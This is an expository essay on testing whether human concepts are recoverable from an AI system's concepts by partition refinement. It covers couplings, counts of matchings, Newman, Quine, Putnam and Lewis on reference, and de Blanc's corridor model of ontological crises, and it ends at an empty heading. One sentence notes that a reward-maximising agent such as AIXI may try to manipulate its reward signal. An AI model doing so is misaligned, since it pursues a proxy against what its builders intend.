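# The shared set of states assumed when human and AI concepts are compared by refinement

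## The refinement test and the shared set it needs

Refinement is a relation between two ways of sorting the same things. One sorting refines another when any two things grouped together in the first are also grouped together in the second. One can test whether a human concept is recoverable from an AI system's concepts by treating each concept as a sorting of situations and checking whether the AI's sorting refines the human one. If it does, anyone who knows how the system classified a situation can work out how a person would have classified it. The test makes sense only when both sortings are of the same situations, but people and AI systems may not divide the world into the same situations. Someone or something must first match the two descriptions, and much of the outcome may depend on how they are matched.

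Comparing human and AI concepts matters because people want to ask AI systems questions, and give them goals, in human terms. If someone records their values as a score for each situation, described as people would describe it, a system that plans over its own internal description of the world cannot use those scores without a translation from its description into the human one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) treats both understanding and controlling AI as communicating concepts between humans and machines, and allows that some concepts belong only to people and others only to machines. Questions raise the same difficulty. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a system to report honestly on latent variables, the quantities in its model that it does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*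 (2026) proves that no training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents is certain to produce an honest one, even if the developers' evaluations during training are always correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent agree on the set of variables. Without that agreement the problem may be undefined, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model.

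### Partitions, refinement and measurability

A partition of a set divides it into non-overlapping blocks that together cover it. Colour partitions a pack of 52 cards into two blocks, and suit partitions it into four. A partition P refines a partition Q of the same set when every block of P lies inside one block of Q. Suit refines colour because all the cards in a suit have the same colour, but colour does not refine suit because the red block contains both hearts and diamonds.

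Databases rely on the same relation. Huhtala, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, in *TANE*, a 1999 paper, used partitions to find which columns of a table determine which others. Their worked example has eight rows, and each column (or group of columns) sorts the rows by their entries:

| Column | Blocks of rows with the same entry |
|---|---|
| A | {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} |
| B | {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} |
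| B and C together | {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6}, {7}, {8} |

B does not refine A, because its block {2, 3, 4} contains row 2 from one block of A and rows 3 and 4 from another, and its block {5, 6} also spans two blocks of A. B and C together do refine A, since their only block with more than one row is {3, 4}, which lies inside {3, 4, 5}. Huhtala and colleagues measure the error of a failed refinement as the smallest fraction of rows that must be deleted for it to hold. For B and A, the error is two rows in eight, or 0.25, because deleting rows 2 and 6 is enough and no single deletion is.

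Let p(s) be the label of the P-block that contains the state s, and q(s) the label of its Q-block. Then P refines Q exactly when q is a function of p, meaning that there is a function g such that q(s) = g(p(s)) for every s. If P refines Q, all the states with a given P-label lie in a single block of Q, so g can send that P-label to the label of that Q-block. Conversely, if such a g exists, two states in the same block of P have the same p and therefore the same q, so they share a block of Q. Calling Q "recoverable" from P means that a state's P-label always determines its Q-label.

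Probability theorists state the condition in terms of measurability. An observer who sees only the value of p can tell whether certain events occurred, and on a finite set these events are the unions of blocks of P. The quantity q is measurable with respect to p when every event of the form "q takes this value" is one of them. By the Doob–Dynkin lemma, this holds exactly when q is a function of p. On a finite set, measurability therefore means that each block of Q is a union of blocks of P, which is the same condition as P refining Q.

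The equivalence can fail on infinite sets. For example, the finest partition of the interval from 0 to 1 divides it into single points. But every event built from single points by complements and countable unions has probability zero or one under the uniform distribution, so in probabilistic terms this partition carries no information. Finite sets avoid this problem and are enough to raise the difficulty about shared states.

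### Two concepts that divide different sets

The human description has a state space S, the set of situations it can distinguish, and the AI's description has a state space S′. The human concept Q is a partition of S, and the AI's concept P is a partition of S′. Refinement is a relation between partitions of the same set, so "P refines Q" is not yet defined.

Suppose a refrigerator monitors milk. Its owners distinguish three conditions, fresh, sour and frozen, and their concept "drinkable" divides these into {fresh} and {sour, frozen}. The monitoring system distinguishes five sensor patterns, numbered 1 to 5, and its alarm unit groups them into {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. These groupings alone are not enough to tell whether the alarm unit's state determines whether the milk is drinkable. That also requires a correspondence between the sensor patterns and the milk's conditions.

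The simplest correspondence is a function c: S′ → S, which assigns one human state to each AI state. Suppose c sends patterns 1 and 2 to fresh, 3 and 4 to sour, and 5 to frozen. The pullback of Q along c is the partition of S′ that puts two states in the same block if Q puts their images in the same block. Here, its blocks are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. The alarm unit's partition and the pullback both divide S′, so the refinement check applies. The alarm unit fails because its block {2, 3} overlaps both blocks of the pullback. If c sent pattern 3 to fresh instead, the pullback's blocks would be {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and the alarm unit would pass.

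A function from S′ to S is a strong requirement, since every AI state must have exactly one human counterpart. A weaker requirement is a third set W with a map to each state space. One can then pull P back along the map to S′ and Q back along the map to S, and compare the results on W. For the refrigerator, W could be a stock of actual cartons, each with a sensor pattern and a condition. Researchers often use a system's inputs as W. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) treats a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is some function of the machine. The concept may be familiar ("the machine refuses to answer") or foreign (a strategic idea in chess that no human player has). To test whether a person has understood it, one asks the person for its value on new inputs and compares the answers with the machine's. In the chess case, the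 shared set consists of board positions, which person and machine can both label without anyone first translating the machine's internal states into human ideas about chess.

W can also be a list of compatible pairs, each with one state from S′ and one from S. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a formalism in which a model of the world consists of features, such as the temperature of a gas, and a partial probability distribution over their values. A transformation from one model to another is essentially a list of which worlds in the first are compatible with which worlds in the second. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a category theorist, points out that this comparison assumes both models describe the same external world. It also points out that the formalism mismatches yes-or-no compatibility with models that use probabilities,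 so several joint distributions will usually fit the same list of compatible pairs.

The critique's suggested repair is to replace the list with a joint distribution from which each model's own distribution can be recovered. Such a joint distribution, which combines two separately given variables and preserves the distribution of each, is called a coupling. The suggestion is tentative, because a distribution with gaps may not allow the recovery. Under a coupling, P refines Q when the value of P determines the value of Q with probability one. In the finite case, the pairs with positive probability form a common set W, and their probabilities can be used to measure how close a failed refinement comes to succeeding. Two distributions usually admit many couplings, and whether P refines Q can depend on which one is used.

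Economists faced a version of this problem when they compared sources of information. In *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, Green and Stokey (1978) described a source in two ways. One description lists the possible signals and the probability of each signal given each value of an unknown parameter. The other is a partition of some set X, together with a joint distribution over X and the parameter. Lists of signals are simpler, but partitions are easier to compare. If two sources partition the same X with the same joint distribution, and one partition refines the other, the finer source is clearly more informative. Green and Stokey asked whether a suitable X always exists.

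Green and Stokey started from a criterion due to the statistician David Blackwell. One source is at least as informative as another for every decision exactly when someone can imitate the second source by randomly scrambling the first source's signals, without using the parameter again. Given such a scrambling, Green and Stokey let X be the set of all pairs (y, y′), where y is a signal from the better source and y′ is a signal from the worse. The joint probability of a pair and a parameter value is the prior probability of that value, times the probability of y given that value, times the probability that the scrambling turns y into y′. The better source becomes the partition of X into single pairs, and the worse source becomes the partition that groups pairs by y′. The better source's partition reveals y′ as well as y, but this doesn't affect the comparison because y′ adds no information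 about the parameter for someone who already has y.

The refinement then follows immediately, because a partition into single elements refines every partition of the same set. The substantive question is whether the scrambling exists, and the scrambling also supplies the joint distribution. Requiring one is a real restriction, since many pairs of sources satisfy Blackwell's criterion in neither direction. Even so, the two sources were about the same parameter from the start. Green and Stokey also warn that, on a given X, one source can be more informative than another although its partition does not refine the other's. A failed refinement check is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the question is usefulness for some purpose rather than strict recoverability.

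### What follows from fixing a common set

If there is a function c from S′ to S, then the AI's full state refines every human concept pulled back along c. The pullback gives an AI state s′ the label q(c(s′)), which depends only on s′. The full state partitions S′ into single-element blocks, and each of these lies inside the block of the pulled-back concept that contains its element. The argument assumes nothing about Q, and nothing about c except that it is a function, so it would hold even if c were chosen at random.

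Once c is given, the human concept can always be recovered from the AI's full state, so the check is informative only for coarser partitions of S′, those that lump some AI states together. Under any c, the five sensor patterns determine whether the milk is drinkable, while the alarm unit's three blocks may or may not, depending on c. Database designers take the same fact for granted. When no two rows agree on some set of columns, that set determines every other column, and the algorithm of Huhtala and colleagues skips testing whether it does.

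Research on language models produced a closely related result. Probing means training a small model, the probe, to predict a linguistic label, such as a word's part of speech, from a large model's representations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as estimating how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. They assumed that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same representation. This assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, and it means one could in principle recover the sentence from its representations. So even before training a probe, we know that the representations in BERT, the language model they studied, carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. (If the sentence leaves a label open, so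 does the representation, which makes the result a little weaker than refinement.) Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language but not about BERT, and that the remaining question is how easy the information is to extract, which they did not try to define.

Pimentel and colleagues also made a comparison whose result was not settled in advance. They compared BERT with fastText, which is coarser because it gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT yielded more information about part of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9 per cent of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, the advantage reached about 12 per cent, in English. Some of the measured gains were negative, which is impossible in theory and came from fitting probes on limited data. With those reservations, they found that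 the identity of a word, without its context, already gives most of the information about its part of speech.

The argument about the full state depends on having a function from S′ to S. With a third set or a coupling, two elements of W can share an AI state and differ in their human state. If two cartons both give pattern 3 but one is fresh and the other is sour, no partition of S′, however fine, recovers "drinkable" on that stock of cartons. Whether the full state suffices is then an open question, which granting c would have settled. A function from S to S′ also leaves it open, since it may send two human states to one AI state.

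A refinement that holds on the common set W also holds on every subset of W. Refinement requires any two elements that share a block of P to share a block of Q, and removing elements only removes pairs that have to meet this condition. Grädel and Väänänen (2013), in the logic paper *Dependence and Independence*, call such a condition closed downward and note that any set with a single element satisfies it trivially. Adding elements, however, can destroy a refinement. In the eight-row table, B does not refine A, but it does if rows 2 and 6 are removed, and someone who had seen only the other six rows would report an exact dependence.

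A small shared set therefore makes the test easier to pass. If every carton in the stock is fresh, for example, "drinkable" has the same value throughout, and any AI concept refines it, even one that makes no distinctions. A refinement that succeeds on a small set may fail when cases are added, but one that fails there also fails on every larger set that contains it, provided nobody reclassifies the old cases. A success is more convincing if W contains a wide variety of combinations. Removing cases never makes a successful refinement fail, but it can reduce this variety. Grädel and Väänänen count two variables as independent when every value that occurs for one occurs together with every value that occurs for the other, as when an experimenter drops balls in every combination of size and mass. Removing a few balls can destroy the independence.

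The first step in any actual comparison of a human concept with an AI's is to establish where the correspondence came from. Someone may have stipulated it, derived it from other assumptions, learned it from data, or left it free to vary. The next step is to ask whether the refinement check could have failed given that correspondence and the shared set, because what the check added depends on this.

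## Six states matched in different ways

Suppose whoever runs the refinement check may pair the two sets of states however they like. A person distinguishes six situations, numbered 1 to 6, and has a concept whose value is "present" in situations 1, 2 and 3 and "absent" in 4, 5 and 6. An AI system distinguishes six states, a to f, and its concept sorts them into the blocks {a}, {b, c} and {d, e, f}. The labels don't indicate which letter goes with which number.

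### Counting the matchings

A one-to-one matching pairs each AI state with a different human situation. There are six choices for a, then five for b, and so on, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 matchings. Each turns the two concepts into partitions of the same six pairs, so the refinement check applies.

For the AI's concept to refine the human one, the block {d, e, f} must lie entirely within "present" or entirely within "absent". Each of those contains three situations, so {d, e, f} fills one and the states a, b and c fill the other, which therefore contains both {a} and {b, c}. There are two choices for where {d, e, f} goes, six ways to match its members there, and six ways to match a, b and c with the remaining situations. The AI's concept therefore refines the human one under 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 of the 720 matchings, or one in ten.

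In 36 of the 72 passing matchings, the AI's block {d, e, f} means "present", and in the other 36 it means "absent". The split is even because swapping situations 1, 2 and 3 with 4, 5 and 6 turns any passing matching into another with the opposite meaning. Someone who knows only that a passing matching exists therefore can't tell whether {d, e, f} means "present" or "absent".

The same reasoning works for any block sizes. A matching passes when whole AI blocks fill each of the two human blocks exactly, and every way of filling them gives 6 × 6 = 36 matchings:

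| Sizes of the AI's blocks | Ways to fill the human blocks | Passing matchings out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 72 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 144 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 8 | 288 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 720 |

AI blocks of 2 and 4 can never pass, since four states do not fit into a human block of three. Three blocks of 2 also fail, although each would fit on its own, because blocks of 2 cannot add up to three. The last row is the AI's full state, which passes under every matching. Whether any matching passes depends only on the block sizes, not on what the states are or what the system uses them for.

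A larger common set makes a success more convincing only if the matching was fixed beforehand. A matching drawn at random passes one time in ten. If every block were twice as large, so that the human blocks had six situations each and the AI's had 2, 4 and 6 states, a random matching would pass only one time in 462. A success with a matching fixed beforehand would then be good evidence that the two concepts were related. But someone who searches through all the matchings will find one that passes at either size, so the doubling makes no difference.

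The problem gets worse if the correspondence can be any function from AI states to human situations, not just a one-to-one function. There are then 6⁶ = 46,656 candidates, and one of them sends every AI state to situation 1. Pulling the human concept back along this constant function gives a partition with a single block. Every partition refines it, so every AI concept passes, even the one with blocks of 2 and 4.

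Excluding constant functions does not fix this. A function passes whenever it sends each AI block entirely into "present" or entirely into "absent". With three AI blocks, there are 2³ ways to choose the sides and then three possible situations for each of the six states, so 8 × 3⁶ = 5,832 functions pass, or one in eight. In 1,458 of these, all the blocks go to the same side, so the human concept never varies. The other 4,374 use both values. Any AI concept with at least two blocks can pass this way, through a function that sends one block to situation 1 and everything else to situation 4. One-to-one matchings are stricter only because they preserve block sizes.

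### Matching probabilities

Real situations are not equally common, and two descriptions rarely have the same number of states. A coupling (a joint distribution that preserves each variable's own distribution) deals with both, and probabilities take over the role of block sizes. Suppose the human concept is "present" with probability 0.7 and "absent" with probability 0.3, while the AI's concept has three labels, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Two couplings make the AI's label determine the human value:

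| AI label | Probability | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | present | present |
| B | 0.3 | present | absent |
| C | 0.3 | absent | present |

Both readings give "present" a total probability of 0.7, and both pass the check perfectly. No other reading does, because A is too probable to mean "absent", and B and C together have probability 0.6, which matches neither human value. The two readings contradict each other whenever the label is B or C, which is 60 per cent of the time. One situation with the label B or C and a known human value would be enough to choose between them, but better estimates of how often each label and each human value occurs would not help.

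In general, a coupling under which the AI's label determines the human value exists exactly when the AI's labels can be sorted into groups, one for each human value, so that each group's probabilities add up to the probability of its value.

To see why, suppose first that such a coupling exists. Then there is a function g that, with probability one, gives the human value for each AI label. The human value v occurs exactly when g sends the AI's label to v, so the probability of v is the sum of the probabilities of the labels sent to it. Conversely, suppose the labels can be grouped as required, and let g send each label to the value of its group. Give each pair (label, g(label)) the probability of the label, and every other pair probability zero. The AI's labels keep their probabilities by construction, and the human values keep theirs because the label probabilities in each group add up to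 the probability of that group's value. The six-state case follows by giving every state probability 1/6. The AI's blocks then have probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and each human value has probability 1/2.

If the AI's variable has no atoms, meaning that no single value has positive probability, a suitable coupling always exists. For example, if an activation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, reading values below 0.7 as "present" and the rest as "absent" gives the human probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Any other continuous distribution on the real line can first be rescaled to a uniform one, and a human concept with more values needs more intervals. Reading values above 0.3 as "present" works equally well, as does using any other set of total length 0.7, so there are infinitely many readings.

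When a concept has few labels, a small change in their probabilities can break an exact match. If the AI's probabilities were 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, no grouping would give exactly 0.7, although one would give 0.71. Anyone working with estimated frequencies would have to tolerate small errors, and a concept with many labels can then be matched almost as easily as one without atoms. If the labels' probabilities are added one at a time and none is above 0.002, the running total must at some point come within 0.001 of the probability of "present". A thousand such labels can therefore be matched to any two-valued human concept with an error in at most one situation per thousand, whatever the labels stand for.

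### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers encountered the same freedom when they asked what people can know about things they never perceive. Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), held that we know the qualities of our own percepts but only the structure of the world that causes them. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing about that world. For Newman, two systems have the same structure when their members can be paired one-to-one so that related members of one are paired with related members of the other. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances.

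Suppose someone claims only that some relation gives the world the structure W. That claim is true of any collection with as many members as W requires, because we can pair its members with the dots in a diagram of W and call two members related when a line joins their dots. So the only thing left to discover about the unperceived world is how many things it contains.

The same is true of the six AI states before anyone specifies the system's concept, because some way of sorting them into two groups of three must exist. Specifying the concept adds a little information, since blocks of 2 and 4 can't be sorted into two groups of three. Newman allowed for this, and said that statements about structure are important only when they concern a given, definite relation. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, uses a similar distinction to separate two readings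 of Russell. If we know only that suitable relations exist, our knowledge reduces to a claim about how many objects there are. If our knowledge singles out a structure, it tells us how the objects are related, which is far from trivial, but not which objects they are. Knowing that the AI's blocks have sizes 1, 2 and 3 is knowledge of the second kind, since it rules out some human concepts but leaves open whether the largest block means "present" or "absent".

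Newman thought it would not be enough for Russell to count only "real" relations and exclude those that amount to an arbitrary list of pairs. In his example there are four events, one named with a Latin letter and three with Greek letters, and the required relation links the first event to each of the others. This looks like an arbitrary list, but the relation "named in a different alphabet" links the same events and is real, if trivial. Russell would therefore also have to exclude trivial relations and keep the important ones. Newman thought this hopeless for unperceived events, because all we would know of the rival relations is which events they link, and that is the same for all of them. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which he considered absurd.

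He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two unperceived events to happen near each other. This rescues Russell's theory, but once we know one non-structural fact about the unperceived world, it is hard to explain why we could not know others. Structural realists, who hold that we should believe only what science tells us about the structure of the unobservable world, still face this difficulty. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman give up the spirit of the position they defend.

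### Quine and Putnam on what words refer to

W. V. Quine applied the idea to language using proxy functions, which he defines in *Pursuit of Truth* as explicit one-to-one transformations of the objects that a theory is about. Suppose a proxy function sends every object to the rest of the cosmos. The name "Tabitha" then refers to everything except the cat Tabitha, and "is a cat" becomes true of everything that is the cosmos minus a cat. If all the other predicates change in the same way, every sentence keeps its wording and its truth value. People still say "There's a rabbit" in response to the same sights, and the logical connections between sentences stay the same. Quine concluded that no empirical evidence favours one set of objects over the other. He called the swap gratuitous and did not recommend it, arguing only that it was possible.

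The six-state case is a small example of this. There are ten ways to divide six situations into two groups of three. Any one-to-one matching sends {d, e, f} to some three situations, so it makes the AI's concept refine exactly one of the ten divisions. A matching that fails for the original meanings of "present" and "absent" will therefore pass if those words are reinterpreted to suit it. The 720 matchings are split equally among the ten divisions, 72 to each, which gives a second way to reach the count.

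Hilary Putnam used the same freedom against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of our representations of it, so that even an ideal theory might be false. In *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977), he imagined a theory that is consistent, predicts every observation correctly and has every other virtue one could want except guaranteed truth. If the world contains infinitely many things and the theory implies this, then by logic the theory has a model with as many members as the world has. Putnam pairs the members of the model with the things in the world and carries the model's relations across. Under this pairing, the theory's words refer to things in the world, and everything it says is true. A realist who objects that the words were not intended to refer to these things has to explain what makes some other correspondence the intended one.

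Another version shuffles an existing correspondence. Putnam's appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) proves that if at least one predicate applies to some things but not all in at least one possible world, then the language has a second interpretation that differs from the first but makes the same sentences true in every possible world. The proof permutes the individuals in each world, where possible in a way that changes what some predicate applies to.

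Putnam illustrated the result by reinterpreting "A cat is on a mat". In worlds with both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds with a cat on a mat but no cherry on a tree, both words keep their usual reference. In worlds without a cat on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks. The sentence remains true in exactly the same worlds, since no cherry is ever on a quark. The theorem covers all possible worlds, so considering more cases, even merely possible ones, does not restore the original reference as long as only the truth of whole sentences counts.

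The mathematics is sound. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, argues that mathematical objections to Putnam largely fail. Philosophers dispute the step from the mathematics to the conclusion about reference. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, separates two parts of the argument that Quine and Donald Davidson gave. The first is the formal result that proxy functions provide, which is that language use, described in terms of behaviour, is compatible with many different relations of reference. The second is the premise that use, so described, is all that determines reference. The conclusion that reference is indeterminate requires both, and one can reject the premise while accepting the formal result. Arguments that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation rely on a similar freedom in choosing a mapping.

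### Lewis's reply and what it concedes

In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) accepted the formal result that almost any world can satisfy almost any consistent theory, provided the world has enough things in it. But if making the theory true were the only constraint on what its words refer to, an ideal theory could be wrong only about the size of the world. Lewis found this incredible and inferred that something else must constrain reference. He credited Newman with having anticipated Putnam's argument.

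Lewis favoured a constraint on the things referred to. Most of the countless classes of things are arbitrary, like a class containing a sparrow, a shoe and some ink. A few follow objective similarities and differences in nature, and these are the natural candidates for what a word refers to. Naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are fundamental physical ones such as mass and charge, and others are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them. Cats and puddles need a long chain, but a much shorter one than a random assortment does. The right interpretation best balances making the theory true against choosing natural referents. A class made up of cherries in some worlds and cats in others is very unnatural, so it would be a very poor choice of referent for "cat".

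Putnam objected to any such proposal. He argued that a causal theory of reference does not help, because how the word "causes" gets its reference is as puzzling as how "cat" does. The same is true of "natural". If we add the sentence "words refer to natural classes" to the theory, a shuffled interpretation can make that sentence true as well, by shuffling what "natural" refers to. Lewis replied that this mistakes the constraint for a description of it. An interpretation has to assign classes that are in fact natural, and making a sentence about naturalness true is not enough.

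This reply seems right if there are objective degrees of naturalness, and Putnam's objection does not show that there are none. It also explains how Lewis could accept a distinction that Newman had thought absurd. Newman asked what people could know about relations if they knew only their pattern, which gives them no way to rank the relations. Lewis asked what makes a word refer to one thing and not another, and facts about nature could do this even if nobody had discovered them. Someone comparing a human concept with an AI's is closer to Newman's position, because they must find out which correspondence is right, and it is not enough that a right one exists.

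Both philosophers agree that the pattern alone does not select the correspondence. Newman adds a directly known relation and Lewis adds natural classes, both of which come from outside the structure. Lewis makes this need explicit when he denies that what people say and think settles what they refer to. Even with naturalness added, some candidates may be equally natural. Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain, for example between rabbits and undetached parts of rabbits, and in the earlier example the labels B and C could be equally natural candidates for "absent".

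Even a modest outside constraint on the matching can make the refinement check more selective. Suppose that both sets of six states are ordered, from 1 to 6 and from a to f, and that the matching must either preserve or reverse this order. Only two of the 720 matchings remain. There are 60 ways to sort the AI's states into blocks of 1, 2 and 3. When every matching was allowed, each could pass under some matching, but now only the six whose block of three is {a, b, c} or {d, e, f} can pass. The AI's concept is one of these six and passes under both remaining matchings, but {d, e, f} means "absent" if the order is preserved and "present" if it is reversed. Knowing a single pair, for example that a goes with 1, would be enough to decide between the two matchings.

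## A corridor of four cells redescribed as five

When nobody supplies the pairs, a correspondence can still be derived from what each description predicts. Two states correspond if the same actions, taken from either, lead to the same observations. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used this idea to transfer a goal from one description of the world to another.

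The agent in the paper has a utility function, which gives a score to each state in its model of the world (its "ontology"). Programmers wrote the scores by hand, so they had to understand the states. If the agent later adopts a better model with different states, the old scores don't cover them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature. Classical physics explains temperature by the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no reference to atoms. The reference entry *Ontological crisis* applies the term to people too, such as a believer who loses faith in God and must work out which old goals still make sense.

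An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own observations, since the possible observations never change. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, works this way. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He wanted programmers to score the states of one model they understand, and a procedure to translate those scores to every other model the agent might adopt.

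### Two models with the same sensors and motors

De Blanc considers only finite state models, which have a finite set of states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. The move and the reading can both be random. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state (the x is a label, not a power), and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading. Each column describes what follows from one state. Both models must use the same actions and sensor readings, which he treats as fixed features of the agent's body.

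In the old model, the agent stands in a corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows "left end", "right end" or "neither". The goal is to stand at the right end, so old cell 4 has utility 1 and the other cells have utility 0. The agent discovers that the corridor has five cells, and new cells 2, 3 and 4 all give the reading "neither". Intuitively, it should now stand in new cell 5. De Blanc allows that one could, at a stretch, argue for new cell 4, because the corridor is longer than expected.

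### Making each model simulate the other

The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. A new state receives the utility of the old state it maps to, just as a pullback gives a state the label of its image. Because φ is stochastic, it may spread a new state over several old ones, and the new state then receives their average utility.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic (the same except for those labels), φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He thought the nearly isomorphic case was the relevant one in practice, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

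To say how close a map comes to an isomorphism, he adds a second stochastic map from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He then borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, where two systems can each simulate the other step by step. To simulate a move in the new model, one translates the current new state into old states, applies the old model, and translates the result back. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the maps should satisfy four conditions as nearly as possible:

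| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The old model simulates the new model's moves | φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ for every action x |
| The new model simulates the old model's moves | φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x |
| New states give the same readings as their old counterparts | A₀φ ≈ A₁ |
| Old states give the same readings as their new counterparts | A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀ |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)). It is zero when the two agree and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, D is the sum over the columns. De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

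Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula displayed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, which the matrix sizes rule out. The version above follows the paper's text.) Nothing in the corridor is random, so each column contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the simulation gives the correct outcome. A perfect pair of maps would score zero.

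### Why no map is exact

Suppose φ were exact, so that a new cell and its old counterpart always gave the same reading, and translating before a step gave the same result as translating after it. New cell 1 gives the reading "left end", and old cell 1 is the only old cell that does, so φ must send new cell 1 to old cell 1 with certainty. A step right from these cells leads to new cell 2 and old cell 2, so φ must send new cell 2 to old cell 2. By the same argument, two more steps right show that φ must send new cell 3 to old cell 3 and new cell 4 to old cell 4. But new cell 4 gives the reading "neither" and old cell 4 gives "right end", so no exact map exists, even among stochastic ones.

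The objective is slightly different because it tests the moves by translating into the old model and back, but it can't reach zero either. A step right in the old model always ends in old cell 2, 3 or 4, so after translation back, every simulated step right is a mixture of the three distributions that φ⁻¹ gives for those cells. In the new model, a step right ends with certainty in new cell 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on where it began. A mixture gives an outcome with certainty only if every distribution in it does, so three distributions cannot produce four different certain outcomes.

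### The fitted map

De Blanc searched for good maps by hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score. Starting from random values, the program found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ, shown with the values of two old concepts under it:

| New cell | Old counterpart | "At the right end" | "In the left half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
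| 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | no | no definite value |
| 4 | 3 | no | no |
| 5 | 4 | yes | no |

The translated goal gives new cell 5 a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as intuition suggests. In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends each end of the old corridor to the matching end of the new one. It sends old cell 2 mostly to new cell 2 (0.715) and partly to new cell 3 (0.270). It sends old cell 3 mostly to new cell 4 and partly to new cell 3, in nearly the same proportions.

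De Blanc says that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is fair for the old cells, since the two end cells always return to themselves and the two inner ones do so with a probability of about 0.85. It is too generous for the new cells, where cells 2 and 4 return with probability 0.715 and cell 3 with only 0.276. New cell 3 is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours than as itself.

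The even split of the middle cell reflects the symmetry of the corridor. Reflecting both corridors and swapping left with right throughout turns the fitted maps into another pair with the same score, in which 0.503 and 0.496 have changed places. The small difference between them is therefore no reason to count the middle cell as old cell 2. The reported maps score about 6.9 when calculated from the matrices with natural logarithms, where lower is better. A φ that sends the middle cell entirely to old cell 2 scores 7.3 at best, as does one that sends it entirely to old cell 3.

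### Which concepts carry over

The common set for the refinement check consists of the six pairs of new and old cells to which φ gives positive probability. New cell 3 appears in two of them, once with old cell 2 and once with old cell 3. On this set the new cell always determines whether the old cell is at the right end, so "at the right end" is recoverable. "In the left half" is not recoverable, because old cell 2 is in the left half and old cell 3 isn't, yet both are paired with new cell 3. If the agent spent equal time in each new cell, the best guess from the new cell about whether the old cell is in the left half would be wrong about one time in ten.

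Even the agent's full state is not enough to recover "in the left half". The check could fail because the correspondence, which came from the behaviour of the two models, is not a function from new states to old ones. Such a function would have guaranteed that the check succeeded.

The success of "at the right end" is less informative. The sensor reports it directly, so the concept carries over under any map that matches the readings, however it maps the cells in between.

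No single reading shows whether the agent is in the left half, but in the old corridor the agent could find out in two ways. It could step left and check whether it is at the left end, or step right and check whether it is still short of the right end. Both tests give "yes" from old cells 1 and 2 and "no" from old cells 3 and 4. From the new middle cell, the first test gives "no" and the second gives "yes". The old concept fits both tests equally well, so a better search for φ would not show which one the programmers meant.

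This causes fewer problems for a goal than for a concept. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the left half, the middle cell would have had a utility of about 0.5, and the agent would still have preferred new cells 1 and 2.

### What the shared sensors and motors contributed

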